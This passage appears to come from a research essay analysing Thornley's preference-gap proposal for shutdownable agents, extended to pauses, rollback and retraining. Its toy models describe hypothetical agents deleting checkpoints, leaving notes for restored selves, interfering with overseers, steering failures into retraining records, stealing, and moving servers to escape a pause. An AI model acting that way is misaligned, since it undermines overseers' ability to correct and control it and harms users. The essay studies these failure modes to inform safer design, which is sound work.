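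Thornley thinks the condition is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could spend on its work. One exception is accidental resistance. For example, an agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that happens to be the most convenient site. It would leave the button alone if the button were somewhere else. Thornley's remedy is to have several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it's very unlikely to block them all by chance.

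Accidents of this kind could be common with pausing and rollback, because both use up the agent's resources. Checkpoints take up storage, and a program that can pause safely has to keep checking for the pause signal and saving its work. Suppose deleting the checkpoints frees enough storage for the agent to find one more fact in every record. Deletion is then better whatever happens, so a neutral agent reliably deletes them. It does so to get the storage, but the overseers still lose the ability to roll it back. They would need to keep the checkpoints, and the code that handles pauses, where the agent can't alter them.

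A second difficulty is that the agent usually keeps working after a pause, a rollback or retraining. An agent that tries and fails to resist shutdown has wasted its effort, at least if it doesn't care what happens afterwards. But preparing against a rollback can benefit the agent when the rollback happens. If it writes notes for its restored self, it does slightly worse in records without a rollback and better in records with one. Allowing the rollback to have its full effect is then worse in some records, so Neutrality doesn't forbid the notes.

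Overseers can make resistance less attractive. Thornley suggests training agents to dislike it, and pledging not to support or trade with agents that resist. Even a weak and patchy dislike helps, because a neutral agent gains nothing from changing shutdown times that could outweigh it. With four kinds of intervention, designers would have to cover many more forms of resistance, including some that look like ordinary housekeeping, such as deleting files. The dislike would also have to outweigh any practical benefit of resisting, such as the extra fact that the freed storage allows.

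### Setting 299 scales

With 300 records, the agent has 300 utility functions. Designers can take one as the standard, but they must fix the scale of the other 299 relative to it. Thornley proves that a single indifference between two suitable lotteries fixes the relative scale of two shutdown times, and that any other suitable pair would give the same scale. For records, designers would therefore have to train at least 299 indifferences, unless the agent generalises from fewer.

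Designers should compare every record with the same standard record. If they instead compared each record with the next, the errors would build up. With independent errors of about 10% at each step, the scale of the last record would typically be wrong by a factor of more than five.

They could cut the number of scales by treating the four kinds of intervention separately. One set of scales would cover the ten shutdown times, another the five pause patterns, another the three versions and another the two retraining options. The scale for a record would be the product of its four entries. This leaves 9 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 16 relative scales, but it amounts to assuming that the interventions are unrelated. Overseers who roll an agent back are probably more likely to retrain it too.

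### Scales as fixed probabilities

The scales act as a probability distribution that the agent can't change. If the agent cares about facts, its score for an action is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₃₀₀f₃₀₀,

where fᵣ is the number of facts it expects to find given record r, and wᵣ is the scale for that record. An ordinary maximiser of expected facts uses a formula of the same form, but its weights are the probabilities of the records, which depend on the action. Thornley describes the neutral agent as behaving as if it were certain that it couldn't affect these probabilities. It can still have accurate beliefs about them.

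This lets designers choose which probabilities the agent appears to have. If they train it to be indifferent between an extra $1 in a life without a pause and an extra $10 in an otherwise similar life with a pause, it acts as if the pause were a tenth as likely as no pause.

The simplest choice, counting a fact equally in every record, works badly with four gaps. Of the 300 records, 240 include a pause, 200 include a rollback, 150 include retraining and only ten include none of these. An agent with equal scales therefore acts as if it had an 80% chance of being paused, a two-thirds chance of being rolled back and a 1 in 30 chance of none of the three happening.

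Suppose the agent loses one fact by writing notes for a restored version, and the notes save four facts if a rollback happens. It loses one fact in each of the 100 records without a rollback and gains three in each of the 200 with one, so its total rises by 500 and it writes the notes. If the true chance of a rollback is 1%, its user loses 0.96 facts on average because of the notes. The agent also spends its time weakening an intervention that its overseers wanted to work. With scales that match the true 1%, it wouldn't write the notes.

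Finer records make this worse. If the designers use equal scales and add four more pause patterns, the agent's apparent chance of being paused rises from 80% to 89%, even if the overseers never use the new patterns. This happens because the weights depend on how finely the designers describe each kind of intervention, which is unrelated to how often it happens.

Matching the scales to real frequencies would help, but the scales stay fixed when the frequencies change. Suppose the designers give pauses a combined weight of 5%. At 11 a.m., the agent can start an experiment that yields ten facts if it isn't paused and none if it is, or read reports that yield four facts either way. The experiment scores 9.5 and the reports score 4. If the overseers then announce that they will pause the agent at noon, and the agent believes them with 95% confidence, the experiment's true average falls to half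 a fact. The agent still starts the experiment, because it ignores the probabilities of records.

Thornley criticises earlier proposals by Armstrong and Holtman for a similar fault. Their agents act as if shutdown will never come, so they make long-term investments that they are very unlikely to complete before being shut down. A neutral agent with well-chosen scales does better on an average day, but it can't respond to a warning about today. Designers might train it to value facts differently after an announcement, since announcements are part of its trajectory. But if facts in a given record are worth more to the agent without an announcement than with one, it has a reason to influence what its overseers announce.

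## Do gaps along different dimensions interact to make choices exploitable or erratic?

Overseers often pause an agent before they shut it down, and they usually retrain it because something went wrong. Links like these can lead an agent with several preference gaps to make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, take bad risks or reverse its own earlier decisions. Some of these problems arise with a single gap and get worse as designers add more. The published cases concern shutdown times or general decision theory, so the examples with pauses and retraining are extrapolations.

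### Training gaps one dimension at a time

Suppose designers train the fact-finding agent on pairs of futures that differ in shutdown time or in pauses, but not both. The agent learns to choose at random between the futures in each pair, however many facts either offers. During training, it never has to choose between a late shutdown without a pause and an early shutdown with one.

It may still have a firm preference there. For example, it might treat being late and unpaused as worth three facts more than being early and paused. Its preferences then sort the four records into three groups.

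| Group | How the agent ranks futures in the group |
| --- | --- |
| Late and unpaused, or early and paused | By facts, with three extra for late and unpaused |
| Late and paused | By facts |
| Early and unpaused | By facts |

The agent ranks everything within a group by a single number and has no preferences between groups, so its preferences are transitive and never form a loop. Any two futures that differ only in shutdown time or only in pausing fall in different groups, so the agent passes every test its designers gave it.

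This couldn't happen if the agent were indifferent, because indifference is transitive and preference gaps are not. An agent that is indifferent between late and early, and between unpaused and paused, must also be indifferent when both change at once.

The missing gap makes a new money pump possible. Suppose the agent expects a late, unpaused day with five facts, and someone offers it three trades in turn.

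1. An early, unpaused day with five facts. The agent may accept, because only the shutdown time differs.
2. An early, paused day with five facts. It may accept again, because only the pause differs.
3. A late, unpaused day with four facts. It reliably accepts, because four facts plus the bonus of three beats five.

The agent is back where it started, but with one fact fewer. The pump-blocking rules can prevent this. Under Thornley's rule, for example, the agent refuses the second trade because an early, paused day with five facts is worse than the day it already traded away.

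Those rules don't stop the agent from giving up facts to avoid the two interventions together, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the overseers notice something odd and plan to pause the agent for an inspection and then shut it down early. The agent will find ten facts if it leaves them alone and nine if it spends effort on interfering, whether or not they intervene. Interfering cuts the chance of the pause and early shutdown from 90% to 10%. With the bonus of three for avoiding both, leaving the overseers alone scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 13 = 10.3 and interfering scores 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.7, so the agent interferes. If it also had a gap between the record with both interventions and the record with neither, Neutrality would make it leave the overseers alone, because interfering leaves it with one fact fewer in either record.

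With all four kinds of intervention, most pairs of records differ in more than one entry. The 300 records from the earlier count form 44,850 pairs, and only 2,400 (about 5%) differ in exactly one entry. Designers would cover pairs that differ in several entries much better by drawing both records at random than by varying one entry at a time.

Testing one dimension at a time can mislead too. Thorstad describes the aim of POST training as producing an agent that randomises among the available lengths and shows no tendency to extend or shorten its life. An agent offered all four records could choose "late and unpaused" half the time and "early and paused" the other half. It would show no tendency towards late shutdowns or avoiding pauses, even though it never chose the other two records. A better test would count how often the agent chooses each record.

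### Gaps from disagreement between criteria

An agent may also have gaps among futures with the same record, because it cares about several things and has no fixed rate for trading them off. Suppose it scores its reports for speed and accuracy, and prefers one report to another only if the first is at least as good on both and better on one. It then has a gap between (2, 2) and (3, 0), and another between (3, 0) and (1, 1), so it may trade (2, 2) for (3, 0), then trade that for (1, 1), and end up with a report that is worse on both criteria. This is the basic three-option pump, and the same rules block it.

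Those rules don't address the clash between averages and Negative Dominance, which arises here too. Suppose the agent can choose either (1, 1) for certain or a coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3). The coin toss averages 1.5 on each criterion, but under Negative Dominance the agent can't prefer it, because it prefers neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) to (1, 1).

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) discusses a choice like this for Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks but has no settled rate of exchange between them. At first, Negative Dominance seems the easier principle to keep. If Mira has no preference among three prizes when she can pick any of them, it would be strange for her to firmly prefer a coin toss between two of them to getting the third. Averages also ignore whether high scores on the two criteria occur together. A coin toss between (3, 3) and (0, 0) has the same average as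 one between (3, 0) and (0, 3), but only the first offers a chance of doing well on both criteria.

Lederman also derives the preference for the coin toss from two weaker assumptions, so rejecting averages is not enough to avoid it. The first is that the agent values a gamble at its average when only one score is uncertain. The second is Independence, the axiom about mixing a third lottery into two others. The argument, with its numbers adapted to the report-writing agent, has three stages.

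| Possible results | Chance of each | Compared with a certain (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1), (−1, 1), (1, 3), (1, −1) | 1/4 | Equally good |
| (3, 1), (−1, 3), (1, 3), (3, −1) | 1/4 | Better |
| (3, 0), (0, 3) | 1/2 | Better |

In the first row, (3, 1) and (−1, 1) differ only in speed and average (1, 1), and (1, 3) and (1, −1) differ only in accuracy and also average (1, 1). By Independence, the agent is indifferent between the four-way gamble and (1, 1). The second row improves two of the four results, so the agent prefers it to (1, 1). In the third row, (3, 1) and (3, −1) average (3, 0), and (−1, 3) and (1, 3) average (0, 3), which gives the original coin toss. The agent must therefore prefer the coin toss to (1, 1), which violates Negative Dominance.

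*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that the conflict doesn't depend on these simple preferences. It remains if the agent accepts some trade-offs, such as losing one point of speed to gain more than four of accuracy, if extra points on a criterion matter less and less, or if the agent dislikes risk on each criterion. The conflict depends on the agent having a gap between (1, 1) and each of two results, but not between (1, 1) and some point on the line between them.

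### Which principle should go?

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject Negative Dominance. They imagine a job offer with a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holiday at a steady rate would presumably prefer the fixed package. They might do so even if they had no preference between the fixed package and either possible result of the toss. Negative Dominance rules this out, which Francis and Gustafsson call an "overall-ranking fetish" because it gives weight to whether one result beats another overall and not just to the pay and holiday that make results good.

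Tarsney and colleagues also think that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural response for people who believe that some outcomes are incomparable. Lederman is undecided. An agent that gives up Negative Dominance must care about some feature of the gamble as a whole, since it prefers the gamble to (1, 1) but doesn't prefer either prize to (1, 1). An agent has no obvious reason to give up Independence instead, but one that does can still follow a fairly strong theory. Lederman shows that Negative Dominance is compatible with valuing a gamble at its average whenever the agent can rank all the gamble's possible results.

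For designers, the practical effects matter more than which principle is rational, and Negative Dominance has a clear practical drawback. Suppose the report-writing agent faces the same choice 100 times. If it takes (1, 1) every time, its user gets (100, 100). If it always tosses the coin, the user gets (150, 150) on average and has about a 99.9% chance of getting more than 100 on both criteria. Under Negative Dominance, the agent has no preference in any single round. But if it chooses for two rounds at once, the principle allows a preference for tossing, because two tosses have a 50% chance of giving (3, 3), which beats the (2, 2) from taking (1, 1) twice. Whether the agent prefers tossing could therefore depend on whether its user assigns reports one at a time or in pairs.

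### Comparing results state by state

An agent with gaps can also go wrong if it compares options separately for each way the world might turn out. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the fact-finding agent is paused and how many facts it finds.

| Coin | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 4 facts, paused | 5 facts, unpaused |
| Tails | 4 facts, unpaused | 5 facts, paused |

Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two results. A principle that Francis and Gustafsson call Statewise Maximality therefore allows it to have no preference between the plans. But both plans give a 50% chance of a pause, and Plan 2's result with a pause includes one more fact than Plan 1's, as does its result without a pause. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer an option that gives it the same chances of better results, so the agent must prefer Plan 2.

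Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance. They point out that the reasoning behind Statewise Maximality also seems to support preferring any option that is better in some states and worse in none. With three equally likely states, this leads to cyclic preferences.

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 5 facts, unpaused | 4 facts, paused | 4 facts, unpaused |
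| Q | 4 facts, unpaused | 5 facts, unpaused | 4 facts, paused |
| R | 4 facts, paused | 4 facts, unpaused | 5 facts, unpaused |

P beats Q in State 1, and the agent has a gap between them in the other two states. In the same way, Q beats R in State 2 and R beats P in State 3. An agent that preferred a plan for winning in one state, with gaps in the others, would prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P. It might pay for each swap, even though all three plans offer the same chances of the same results.

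Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument starts from cases without gaps. If a fair coin decides between an apple and poison, it shouldn't matter which side brings the apple. The same goes for an orange and poison. They prove that if the coin instead decides between an apple and an orange, it then can't matter which side brings which fruit, even if the agent can't rank apples against oranges. The proof relies on transitivity and on the Sure-Thing Principle, under which an agent ignores any state where its options give the same result.

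### Does sorting by record avoid the conflict?

Sorting futures by record avoids the conflict between Negative Dominance and Independence, as long as the agent can rank everything within each record. The argument about speed and accuracy relied on averaging (3, 1) and (3, −1) to get (3, 0). A paused day and an unpaused one have no average, so that step isn't possible with records.

A very cautious agent could satisfy both principles. It would compare two lotteries only if they gave every record the same probability, and would prefer one only if it was at least as good in every record and better in some. But this agent would be no use for the shutdown problem, because allowing shutdown and resisting it give the records different probabilities. The agent would have no preference between allowing and resisting, so it would sometimes resist.

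A Neutrality+ agent has preferences in such cases, and it still satisfies Negative Dominance. An action with a higher total than another must do better in at least one record, so at least one of its possible results in that record is better than one of the other action's. The agent also satisfies Stochastic Dominance and picks Plan 2, which is better by one fact in both records. But it violates Independence.

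The conflict returns if the agent has gaps within a record. An unpaused day that ends at midnight could result in (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1), and sorting by record doesn't help the agent choose among them. This is a good reason to give the agent a single scale of value within each record, which Neutrality+ requires anyway.

### Records that reveal success or failure

A more practical danger is that a record can reveal how well the work went. Suppose the agent can choose between two methods. The risky one yields ten facts or none with equal chance, and the overseers retrain the agent if it finds none. The careful one always yields six facts, with a 1% chance of retraining for an unrelated reason. The designers have set the agent's scales to match an ordinary day, with a weight of 0.9 on not being retrained and 0.1 on being retrained.

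| Method | Facts if not retrained | Facts if retrained | Agent's score | True average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Careful | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The agent chooses the risky method, although the careful method is better on average. Its beliefs may be accurate, and it knows that the risky method fails half the time, but all the failures fall in the "retrained" record, which has a fixed weight of 0.1. If the risky method worked only one time in a hundred, it would still score 9, despite yielding only 0.1 facts on average.

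The agent would choose the risky method even if it also used up two facts' worth of effort. The method would then make a net gain of eight or a net loss of two, and would still beat the careful method with a score of 7. The user bears the loss, but this isn't a money pump, because the agent gets what it prefers each time.

The problem gets worse the more closely interventions correlate with failure. Suppose the overseers retrain the agent after only some of its failures and never after a success. The cases without retraining then include some failures, which lowers the risky method's score. If the overseers retrain after half of the failures, that score falls to 6, the same as the careful method's. If they retrain less often than that, the agent chooses the careful method.

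Overseers are unlikely to want this solution, since failure is the best reason to retrain an agent. They could instead remove retraining from the record. The agent would then use the true probabilities and choose the careful method, but it would again have a reason to resist retraining. Pausing and rollback cause the same problem whenever overseers use them in response to bad results. An agent with all four gaps therefore has more ways to shift its failures into records with little weight.

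### Surviving as evidence of power

Thornley discusses a related case in which the time of shutdown is evidence about the agent. In his earlier paperclip example, resisting left the agent with one fewer paperclip no matter when shutdown came. Now suppose surviving after resisting would be evidence that the agent is powerful, so it would expect to make ten paperclips in the long life instead of two. Resisting is then worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, and Neutrality doesn't settle the choice.

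Neutrality+ does settle the choice, but in favour of resisting shutdown unless early shutdown has at least seven eighths of the total weight. If a paperclip counts equally at both shutdown times, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent reliably resists.

Thornley doubts this will cause much trouble. Surviving after allowing shutdown would also be good news for the agent, because it suggests that people are willing to let it pursue its goals. He expects the agent to be less sure of this than of its own power. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. In his example, the feeble attempt leads the agent to expect 11 paperclips in the long life, so a neutral agent prefers it to the determined attempt. But the feeble attempt raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 10% to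 10.01%. He adds that these effects shrink as the agent learns more about itself and its overseers.

These replies are fairly convincing for shutdown but weaker for rollback. A feeble attempt to stop a shutdown will probably fail, but a single command might prevent a rollback by deleting the only checkpoint. A rollback can also erase what the agent has learned about its overseers and its own abilities, so its estimates may never settle.

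### Managing the news

An agent can also act so that a record becomes good news. Thornley adapts an example from Soares and colleagues in which a money-making agent is due to receive $2 and will learn the result of a coin toss. If the news is bad, it makes no more money and shuts down late. If the news is good, it will probably be shut down early with $2, but it will make another $3 if it keeps running. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good.

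| Action | Late with $2 | Early with $2 | Late with $5 | Average if early | Average if late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't interfere | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | $2 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | $2 | $3.33 |

Building the robot doesn't change the average if shutdown comes early and raises it if shutdown comes late, so a neutral agent reliably builds it. In other cases, the agent would arrange to be shut down after bad news.

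Thornley replies that the agent has to bind itself in advance. Once it has heard the good news, Neutrality makes it allow shutdown. Binding itself also normally costs something. If the robot costs $1, the averages fall to $1 and $2.33. They total $3.33, less than the $4.50 for not interfering, so a Neutrality+ agent with equal scales doesn't build it. With these numbers, it would build a robot that cost less than about 42 cents.

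Thornley also argues that the agent would make little effort to hide what it was doing. Suppose it can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 1% chance that its overseers shut it down at once, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99% chance of immediate shutdown. The agent ignores the chances of shutdown, so it prefers the cheaper, open method, and its overseers can step in. If the agent could bind itself both cheaply and secretly, it could do almost as well as possible by arranging to shut itself down after all but the very best news. Thornley considers that fairly harmless, because the agent would gain little more by also resisting shutdown after the best news.

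With a gap for retraining, managing the news could take much less effort and look innocent. Suppose an experiment is equally likely to yield 12 facts or 4, and the overseers retrain the agent on 10% of days whatever it finds. With weights of 0.9 for outcomes without retraining and 0.1 for outcomes with it, the experiment scores 8. The agent could also write an alert that asks for retraining if the result is poor, using time in which it could have found two more facts. If the overseers almost always follow the alert, the agent finds 10 facts when they don't retrain it and 2 when they do, for a score of about 9.2, so it writes the alert. The user's average falls from 8 facts to 6, and the chance of retraining rises from 10% to about 50%.

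Openness gives little protection here, because the overseers might welcome an agent that reports its failures. The agent wastes effort sorting its good and bad days into different records, but it doesn't resist anything.

### How neutral agents violate Independence

Managing the news is possible because a neutral agent's preference between two lotteries can reverse when a third is mixed in, as Thornley shows.

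| Lottery | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | $1 (80% chance) | $6 (20% chance) |
| Y | $1 (20% chance) | $5 (80% chance) |
| Z | Never happens | $1 (certain) |

The agent prefers X to Y, because X is just as good if shutdown comes early and $1 better if it comes late. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets Z or the lottery it has chosen. With X, the average payoff if shutdown comes late drops to $1.83, because most late shutdowns come from Z. With Y, it drops only to $2.78. Both mixtures still give $1 if shutdown comes early, so the agent prefers the mixture with Y.

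This lets someone pump an agent that doesn't look ahead, even though its preferences are complete over the lotteries on offer. Suppose the agent has equal scales and holds the mixture of X and Z. Before the toss, it pays 10 cents to replace X with Y. If the coin gives it Y, it pays another 10 cents to get X back. It ends up with X minus 20 cents or Z minus 10 cents, when it could have had X or Z without paying.

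An agent with foresight would foresee switching back and refuse the first trade. But if it held the mixture of Y and Z, it would pay up to about 47 cents before the toss to prevent anyone from offering it X afterwards. X resembles allowing shutdown and Y resembles resisting it, so this payment serves the same purpose as building the robot.

Thornley recognises that the threat of such pumps might lead an agent to change its own preferences so that it prefers Y to X, and then to resist shutdown. He gives the same replies as he does about managing the news. Such changes would probably be difficult and use many resources, the way that used the fewest would probably be easy to notice, and the agent could hardly do better than to make itself shut down after all but the best news.

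The agent may not need a robot or new preferences to bind itself. Thornley also relies on resolute choice to protect agents with gaps from money pumps. A fully resolute agent could plan before the toss to take Y and then do so, even though it would by then prefer X. It would avoid the pump, but it would also resist shutdown after good news, without giving anything up to bind itself.

Designers can avoid this with a weaker rule such as Dynamic Strong Maximality, which lets the agent drop a plan when it prefers to deviate. After good news the agent prefers to allow shutdown, so it drops any plan to resist. It may still pay to bind itself in advance, so overseers would need to make binding expensive. But an agent that sometimes wastes a few cents by dropping plans is much safer than one that carries out every plan it has made.

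## What does an agent with many gaps stop caring about, and what does that cost?

An agent that ignores its chances of being shut down also ignores that bad behaviour can get it shut down. Thornley calls this recklessness and illustrates it with an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance and can either work or steal.

| Action | Money at first | Chance of early shutdown | Further money if it keeps running | User's average |
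| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | $1 | 1% | $100 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | 99% | $100 | $3 |

Stealing brings in $2 instead of $1 if shutdown comes early, and $102 instead of $101 if it comes late. A neutral agent therefore reliably steals, gaining one dollar either way while its user loses $97 on average.

### Each gap removes a reason for care

An agent whose only gap is for shutdown still has ordinary reasons to behave well, because overseers often respond to bad behaviour with something milder. If they would pause the agent for an inspection, it takes the lost working time into account when deciding how to behave. Once it also has a gap for pausing, it ignores that loss.

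Suppose the fact-finding agent can copy material from an archive it has no permission to use. This shortcut gives the agent one extra fact but makes all four interventions more likely. The table below is a made-up illustration in which the losses add together. The last column gives the shortcut's value to an agent with gaps for the intervention in that row and all those above it.

| Intervention | Rise in its chance | Facts lost if it happens | Average loss | Value of the shortcut to the agent |
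| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early shutdown | 2 points | 30 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Pause | 30 points | 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Rollback | 10 points | 8 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Retraining | 10 points | 5 | 0.5 | +1 |

When the agent takes the shortcut, the user gets 1.5 fewer facts on average. An agent with gaps for shutdown and pausing still avoids the shortcut, but one that also has a gap for rollback takes it. With all four gaps, the agent would take a shortcut even if it gained only a hundredth of a fact by doing so.

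The same thing happens with honest mistakes. Suppose that checking its work means the agent finds one fewer fact, but cuts the chance of a rollback from 20% to 2%. If a rollback loses ten facts, checking prevents the loss of 1.8 facts on average, which is more than the one given up. An agent with a gap for rollback skips the check. It would check only if the mistakes also spoiled enough of its results, because skipping the check would then leave it with fewer facts whether or not a rollback followed.

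Penalties outside the intervention record still deter the agent. If a bank fined the user $5 for half of all thefts, regardless of when shutdown came, a theft would lose 50 cents on average and the agent would work instead of stealing. But the agent would then have a reason to hide any thefts from the bank, and doing so might also hide them from its overseers.

### Why overseers can't keep the threat of a pause

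In an earlier essay on the proposal, Thornley argues that an agent that cares only about how much money it makes and when can't be trained to accept interventions but still behave well to avoid them. Suppose the overseers dislike what such an agent is doing and will almost certainly shut it down soon. It can focus on making money, or give up some of that money to disable the shutdown button. Focusing on money offers the same sums with the same probabilities as stealing, and disabling the button offers the same as working. So an agent that works rather than steals will also disable the button.

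This argument also applies to the other interventions. If the agent would give up a dollar's worth of misconduct to avoid a pause, it would also give up a dollar to break the pause control, as long as that prevented the pause equally well. The solution is to make the agent care about the acts themselves, so that it dislikes stealing regardless of how the overseers respond.

### Do Thornley's replies survive a gap for retraining?

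Thornley makes three replies to the worry about recklessness. The first is that any imperfectly aligned agent will sometimes do things people don't like. That is true however many gaps the agent has, but the archive example suggests that the agent will do such things more often with each added gap.

He also argues that the harm is limited, because the agent lets its overseers shut it down afterwards. More gaps strengthen this argument, because overseers who are unsure what happened can also pause the agent and investigate, and it won't use any resources to stop them. However, they can only limit the harm that comes after they notice. For example, rolling the agent back to an earlier version doesn't return the stolen money.

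His third reply is that overseers can retrain the agent to care about more of what people value. Suppose they make it dislike theft enough to lower the initial value of stealing from 2 to 0. Working is then better by one whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent works. The change doesn't make it resist shutdown, because neither focusing on its work nor disabling the button involves theft.

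A gap for retraining helps with this plan in one respect. Thornley worries that an agent that understands its situation might pretend to have good preferences during training so that nobody changes its real ones. An agent with a gap for retraining has no reason to put effort into pretending, so its faults should be easier to see.

But the prospect of retraining no longer discourages misconduct. Overseers can't expect to prevent theft by announcing that they will retrain any agent that steals. They have to find each kind of misconduct, in tests or after it has done damage, and train against it. An agent with four gaps needs more of these corrections than an agent with one, because it has fewer other reasons to behave.

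Each correction also has to be stronger. Suppose retraining makes the agent treat a theft as a $2 loss. A neutral agent would still steal if theft brought in $3 more than working. If the agent also counted the $100 it would probably lose through early shutdown, it wouldn't steal unless theft brought in over $100 more.

The new dislike must also apply across the intervention records. In the earlier count, 200 of the 300 records included a rollback. If the agent learned to dislike theft only in lives without a rollback, stealing would be worse by one dollar in 100 records and better by one dollar in 200. With equal scales, the agent would keep stealing. Scales that reflected how rare rollbacks really are would fix this particular fault.

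So retraining reckless agents still works if the misconduct is easy to notice and the damage is small. It works badly for rare acts that do serious harm the first time, and the preference gap about retraining does nothing to prevent them.

### Thorstad's objection about performance

Recklessness is part of a broader complaint from Thorstad, who argues that neutral agents have a high "safety tax". They give up a lot of performance for safety because they don't value the extra work that a longer life allows.

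In Thorstad's example, an agent moves around a small grid that holds two coins. The game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An agent with ordinary training often learns to press the button and collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. If the short game offers one coin and the long game offers 100, the neutral agent averages 50.5 coins, while an agent that always presses the button gets 100. This gap grows without limit as the number of coins in the long game increases.

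*Towards shutdownable agents*, the study that Thorstad criticises, accepts part of this. It says that total coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness than its own score, which measures an agent only against what was possible in the length of life it chose. It doesn't use the total because an agent could score well on it only by reliably choosing longer lives, which POST forbids.

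With two possible lengths, the neutral agent always gets at least half as many coins as one that reliably chooses the richer game. More gaps weaken that guarantee. An agent that chose evenly among 300 records when only one offered coins would get 1/300 of the available coins.

However, the agent in this example knows exactly how long each game will last. Agents should normally be uncertain about this, and an uncertain agent doesn't have to choose a length at random. In Thornley's choice between exploiting and investing, a Neutrality+ agent invests, and with a 1% chance of early shutdown its user makes $2.97 on average instead of $1.

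The agent can also be patient over longer periods. Thornley describes a choice between spending, which yields one unit of value now and nothing afterwards, and investing, which yields nothing now and ten units at every later step. Suppose shutdown could come after any of the first ten steps, and the agent gives each possibility equal weight. Summed over the ten possibilities, spending scores 10 and investing scores 450.

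Equal weights can still make an agent too cautious. Suppose the agent can give up $1 for a return that it gets only if it reaches the last of the ten shutdown times. It will do so only if the return is over $10, even if it almost always runs that long. Designers can correct this by giving more weight to the shutdown times they expect.

Thorstad is still right that the loss has no upper limit, because uncertainty doesn't make the agent care about running longer. If the $100 in the theft example were $1 million, a neutral agent would still steal for one extra dollar. The user's average would fall from $990,001 to $10,002.

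The same thing can prevent good behaviour. Suppose the user would happily let the agent run longer if it asked. Asking takes $1 of effort and raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 90%, and a longer run earns another $100. The user would gain $79 on average, but the agent doesn't ask.

People can often avoid this loss for shutdown by setting long runs themselves. Pauses are harder to manage because they can happen many times a day. Suppose an agent stops for approval 20 times a day and waits ten minutes each time. Spending one minute on a clearer request would halve each wait, saving a net 80 minutes a day. If the record gives the length of each pause, the agent won't spend that minute. If the record says only whether a pause occurred, the agent will write clearer requests, but it will also have a reason to rush its overseers through a safety inspection.

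Whether the gaps are worth the lost usefulness depends on how likely agents are to resist without them, and Thorstad thinks the evidence that they would resist is weak. Considering only the lost usefulness, the objection is much stronger against a gap for pausing than against one for shutdown.

### Why a neutral robot still looks out for cars

Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. A robot that doesn't care when it is shut down can therefore still prefer not to be hit by a car, because a car that wrecks it doesn't send that signal.

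In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the signal at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has a 50% chance of doing four units of work, one at each of the first four steps, and a 50% chance of being wrecked and doing none, for an average of two units. If it waits for the road to clear, it loses one step and does three units for certain. Both choices lead to the same shutdown time, so the robot compares them in the ordinary way and waits.

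This protection can fail if overseers respond to accidents by sending the signal. Suppose they shut down wrecked robots after the second step and almost never shut down others early. The wrecks then fall in the group of lives with an early shutdown, and the successful crossings in the group with a late one.

| Action | Work if shutdown is early | Work if shutdown is late | Score with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 | True average |
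| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Wait | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 3 |

The robot now crosses. Overseers can prevent this by leaving a wrecked robot's shutdown time unchanged. If the robot has more gaps, they would also have to repair it without sending a pause signal and reload its damaged memory without sending a rollback signal. Otherwise the robot has less reason to avoid accidents that lead to repairs or reloading.

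### Accidents and interventions

A power cut can stop an agent as a pause does, and a disk failure can erase the same memories as a rollback. If Thornley's definition of shutdown also covered these cases, the difference would depend on whether the agent received the right signal.

| Event | Signal received? | What the agent may do beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseers pause the agent | Yes | Nothing, if preventing it costs anything |
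| The power fails | No | Buy a battery |
| Overseers pull out the plug without warning | No | Buy a battery |
| Overseers restore an earlier version | Yes | Nothing, if preventing it costs anything |
| A disk fails and the system loads an old backup | No | Keep extra copies of its memory |

The third row shows the main weakness of this definition. An agent that guards against power cuts also guards against people who unplug it, because its preferences don't distinguish between the two. The extra copies in the last row are also a problem, because the agent could use them to recover what a rollback was meant to erase. To prevent this, overseers would have to store the copies themselves and roll them back too.

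Designers could instead count every stop as a pause and every loss of memory as a rollback. The agent would then have no reason to resist being unplugged, but it would also stop saving its work before a storm. That seems like a bad tradeoff for an agent that does important work.

### What happens when the agent can't tell?

Unclear cases are a bigger problem than they appear, because an agent with gaps ignores the probabilities it would need to resolve them. Suppose the fact-finding agent learns that its server will stop at noon. It is 95% confident that its overseers are about to pause it and 5% confident that the cause is a power cut. If it moves to another server, it loses one fact. Moving would save six facts in a power cut but none in a pause, because the pause signal would also reach the agent on the new server.

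On average, moving loses the user 0.7 facts. But the agent considers the two records separately. Moving gains five facts on the record without a pause, where the stop must be a power cut, and loses one on the record with a pause. The agent gives the first record a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, so moving scores 4.4 more than staying, and the agent moves. It would do so even if it were 99.9% confident that the stop was a pause.

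To the agent, whether a stop is a pause or an outage is the same question as which record it will end up in, and it ignores the answer when deciding what to do. If the overseers sent the signal only to the old server, the agent would also escape the pause.

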